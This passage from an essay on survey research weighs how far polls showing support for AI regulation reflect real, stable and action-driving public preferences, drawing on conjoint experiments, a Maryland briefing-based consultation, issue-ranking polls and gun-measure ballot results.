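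Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that 15% of Britons took a side on a fictitious Monetary Control Bill and 11% on a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to take a side, while those who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely. Rather than answering at random, respondents seemed to guess what a bill was about and then answer from their party loyalties and the political debates of the day. Smith gives a similar American example, in which people who wanted to curb inflation supported a Monetary Control Act because they assumed it would do that, though the real act concerned bank regulation.

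Smith points out that a free-market conservative can sincerely oppose a higher minimum wage without knowing the current rate. Similarly, a respondent who has never heard of pre-release testing for AI may support it because she thinks powerful products, including AI, should pass tests. She makes up her answer on the spot, but bases it on a principle she really holds. Her support may therefore be a decent guide to her first reaction to a testing law, but it is a poorer guide to what she will think after an opponent calls the law a new bureaucracy or a politician she dislikes endorses it.

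Offering a "don't know" option doesn't cleanly remove non-attitudes either. In the American election studies, people who were torn between the options or thought it depended gave 34% of the answers that took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960.

Researchers can also look for non-attitudes as Converse did, by questioning the same people again. Dreksler and colleagues re-interviewed 775 of the Americans from 2018, but their preliminary results don't compare each person's answers across the two years. That comparison could show little for the item on careful management, because 83% agreed in one year and 91% in the other. If people's answers in the two years were unrelated, about 76% would still agree both times (0.83 × 0.91), and if opinions were as stable as the totals allow, 83% would. An item that splits people more evenly would make it much easier to tell settled opinions from improvised ones.

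### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Respondents commit themselves to more when a question makes them give something up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg had 14,239 members of online panels in seven countries choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each option and estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

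Every proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

A safety aim raised a proposal's chance of being the preferred one by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. Government authorship and international scope added only about three points each. The 12 points understate how often safety won, because in 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which then couldn't affect the choice. If *p* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

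$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.57\,p = 0.56 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p \approx 0.61$$

When people had to choose between safety and innovation, roughly 61% chose safety and 39% chose innovation. This is a clear majority for safety, but far below 91%.

Before the experiment, the same people rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" at an average of 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares each country's average with what its respondents chose.

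| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Preferred authors of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Governments | International |
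| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

China had the highest agreement with regulation, but its preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.072). Brazilians and Germans who agreed that AI requires regulation may have had opposite ideas about who should write it. Agreement also rose with education and income, but the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. A politician who saw only the agreement scores would probably misjudge which groups care most about safety.

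The conjoint design is also less vulnerable to careless respondents than an agree/disagree item is. Only 61% passed an attention check, and people chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time, so a proposal's position mattered about as much as its aim. Safety appeared equally often in both positions, so this kind of carelessness could not favor it and instead pulled the results towards an even split. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

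The order of the topics also hints at which preferences people already had. The preference for safety was about as strong in the first set of choices as in later ones. The preference for government over firms grew by four points between the first set and the second. It averaged only about three points overall, so it must have been close to zero at the start. Many respondents may have had no view on who should write the rules until they compared a few proposals.

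The experiment still leaves out much of what a legislator has to decide. Every proposal was a form of regulation, so respondents couldn't choose to have no regulation. They could rate both proposals in a pair poorly, yet even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint, which Lundgren and Tallberg take as a sign of broad support for regulation. But no proposal stated what it would cost, and respondents who gave up "technological innovation" weren't told of any product or job they would lose.

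### Deciding after a briefing

*Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, tests whether support survives counterarguments by presenting them before people decide. In the summer of 2025, the program gave 1,202 American adults a briefing on AI and described six proposals. For five of the proposals, respondents rated arguments for and against, which experts from each side had reviewed. Respondents then rated each of the six proposals from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", and said whether they favored it. The survey took about 20 minutes.

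| Proposal | Favor | Rated above "just tolerable" | Found arguments for it convincing | Found arguments against it convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing AI that makes important decisions before its release | 79% | 70% | 77–84% | 59–69% |
| Government audits of such AI once in use | 78% | 70% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Disclosing how AI was trained, at the government's request | 74% | 65% | 78–80% | 59–66% |
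| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 80% | 74% | 83–84% | 53–57% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 74% | 82% | 53–56% |
| Treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 66% | 74–81% | 60–64% |

A majority of respondents found each opposing argument convincing. The most convincing, at 69%, was that federal bureaucrats could build their own biases into the tests. Since 79% went on to favor testing, at least 48% must have supported it despite finding that argument convincing. That is a stronger position than agreeing with a statement presented without counterarguments.

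The word "convincing" may overstate how persuasive respondents found the arguments, though. Only 25% found the argument about bureaucrats *very* convincing, while 47% said so of the argument that untested software had wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Respondents rated each argument separately, so an agreeable person could call all of them somewhat convincing without weighing any against another. The 79% support for testing also includes at least nine points from people who did no more than tolerate it, since only 70% rated it above "just tolerable". The final question did not offer a "not sure" option.

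Parts of the briefing were slanted toward supporters. It compared testing AI to testing new drugs, and the supporters' arguments described real victims, while the opponents' were mostly about principles. Opponents did warn that companies would pass their costs on to consumers, but respondents saw no estimate of the amount.

The consultation had no comparison group that read no briefing, so it can't show how much the briefing changed opinions. Support was almost the same as in a similar 2024 consultation, when 81% favored testing and 77% favored audits, according to Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That stability could mean people's considered opinions are steady, or just that similar briefings have similar effects. However, support for the weapons treaty fell from 81%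 to 74%.

A more basic objection is that people who have just studied a briefing no longer represent the public. The program weighted its sample to match American adults on age, income, party and other traits, but most adults will never read a briefing like this. Of the respondents, 31% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. This is a strong objection to using the 79% to forecast a vote, because voters would learn about the proposal from advertisements and politicians instead.

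It is weaker when the aim is to learn what people would want after hearing both sides, which is arguably what a legislator should care about. Ordinary polls also have this problem. Bold Decision also briefed its respondents on SB 1047, but its briefing was much shorter and more one-sided.

The consultation's findings on testing apply to software that decides on loans, jobs or medical coverage. Although respondents read that some experts fear uncontrollable AI, none of the six proposals covered tests for the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed.

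### Costs that some people would welcome

Pollsters often mention a measure's drawback by adding "even if" to the question, as Quinnipiac did when it asked about independent safety standards. The advocacy group Demand Progress reports in *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The 22-point difference may not be due to the drawback alone, because the questions also concerned different measures.

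Slower progress is a weak test of support, because many of the 64% of adults who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly would count it as a benefit. Losing ground to China is a better test, since few Americans would welcome it. In an April 2026 poll, a majority of 2,702 registered voters still preferred stricter regulation when that was the trade-off (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). However, that loss is uncertain and would fall on the country as a whole.

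None of these questions included a cost to the respondent. A pollster could tell each of three randomly assigned groups about a different price increase, saying that mandatory testing would add $1, $5 or $20 a month to the price of a chatbot, and measure how quickly support falls as the increase grows. Regular users might react very differently from people who have never paid for a chatbot.

### How high AI ranks

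Politicians also need to know how much a preference matters to the people who hold it. In October 2026, 21% of respondents told Navigator Research that AI was among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. AI ranked level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%). At most about a third of the 66% who wanted more regulation of AI can have put it in their top five. The share naming AI is rising fast, however, up from 7% in December 2025 and 11% in August 2026.

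People can sincerely hold a preference that they rank low. Most people want safe drinking water and would be angry to lose it, but few would name it as a top issue while their water is safe. A list of five also forces people to leave things out, so a family struggling with rent may omit AI even if they sincerely want AI companies to test their models. The ranking does affect political pressure. A senator who votes against a popular AI bill has less to fear if most of the bill's supporters will choose a candidate based on the cost of living. A company that strongly opposes the bill may then have more influence on her than a large but inattentive majority.

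### From poll answers to votes

Ballot measures are a rare chance to test whether people vote the way they answer polls. In November 2016, Maine and Nevada voted on extending background checks to most private gun sales. National polls regularly found more than 80% support for such checks. Nevada's measure passed with just over 50% of the vote, and Maine's failed with about 48%.

Part of the gap must come from location, since the polls were national and gun ownership is common in both states. But voters were also deciding on a detailed law after a long campaign, in which opponents could attack specifics such as the rules on lending a gun to a friend. A bill on AI testing would face similar attacks. If support fell as much as the gap in Maine, none of the six Maryland proposals would keep its majority. Opposition to AI rules may well be less organized locally than opposition to gun laws, so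 the comparison is a warning rather than an estimate of the likely drop.

For AI safety measures, research that tracks whether people act on their stated opinions, such as by voting or paying, is hard to find. The closest studies mostly concern which messages make people willing to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a randomized trial by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100 for willingness to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilization and that nearer harms, such as lost jobs, raise more concern.

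According to the LessWrong post, the trial is consistent with real behavior, because the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, drew only about 300 people in London. But protest turnout is poor evidence about public support, since few people who favor food inspections have ever marched for them. Willingness to act is also self-reported, and it may exceed what people actually do, as poll support exceeded votes in Maine.

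Researchers could measure action directly. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a project proposal on Manifund, proposes showing people different messages about AI's harms and recording whether they sign a petition or join a campaign group. This would show which messages lead to action, but wouldn't by itself show how many people who say they support safety testing in a survey would act on that support. To measure that, researchers would have to record each person's support first and later offer them a real choice, such as giving part of their survey payment to a group that lobbies for testing or to one that lobbies against it.
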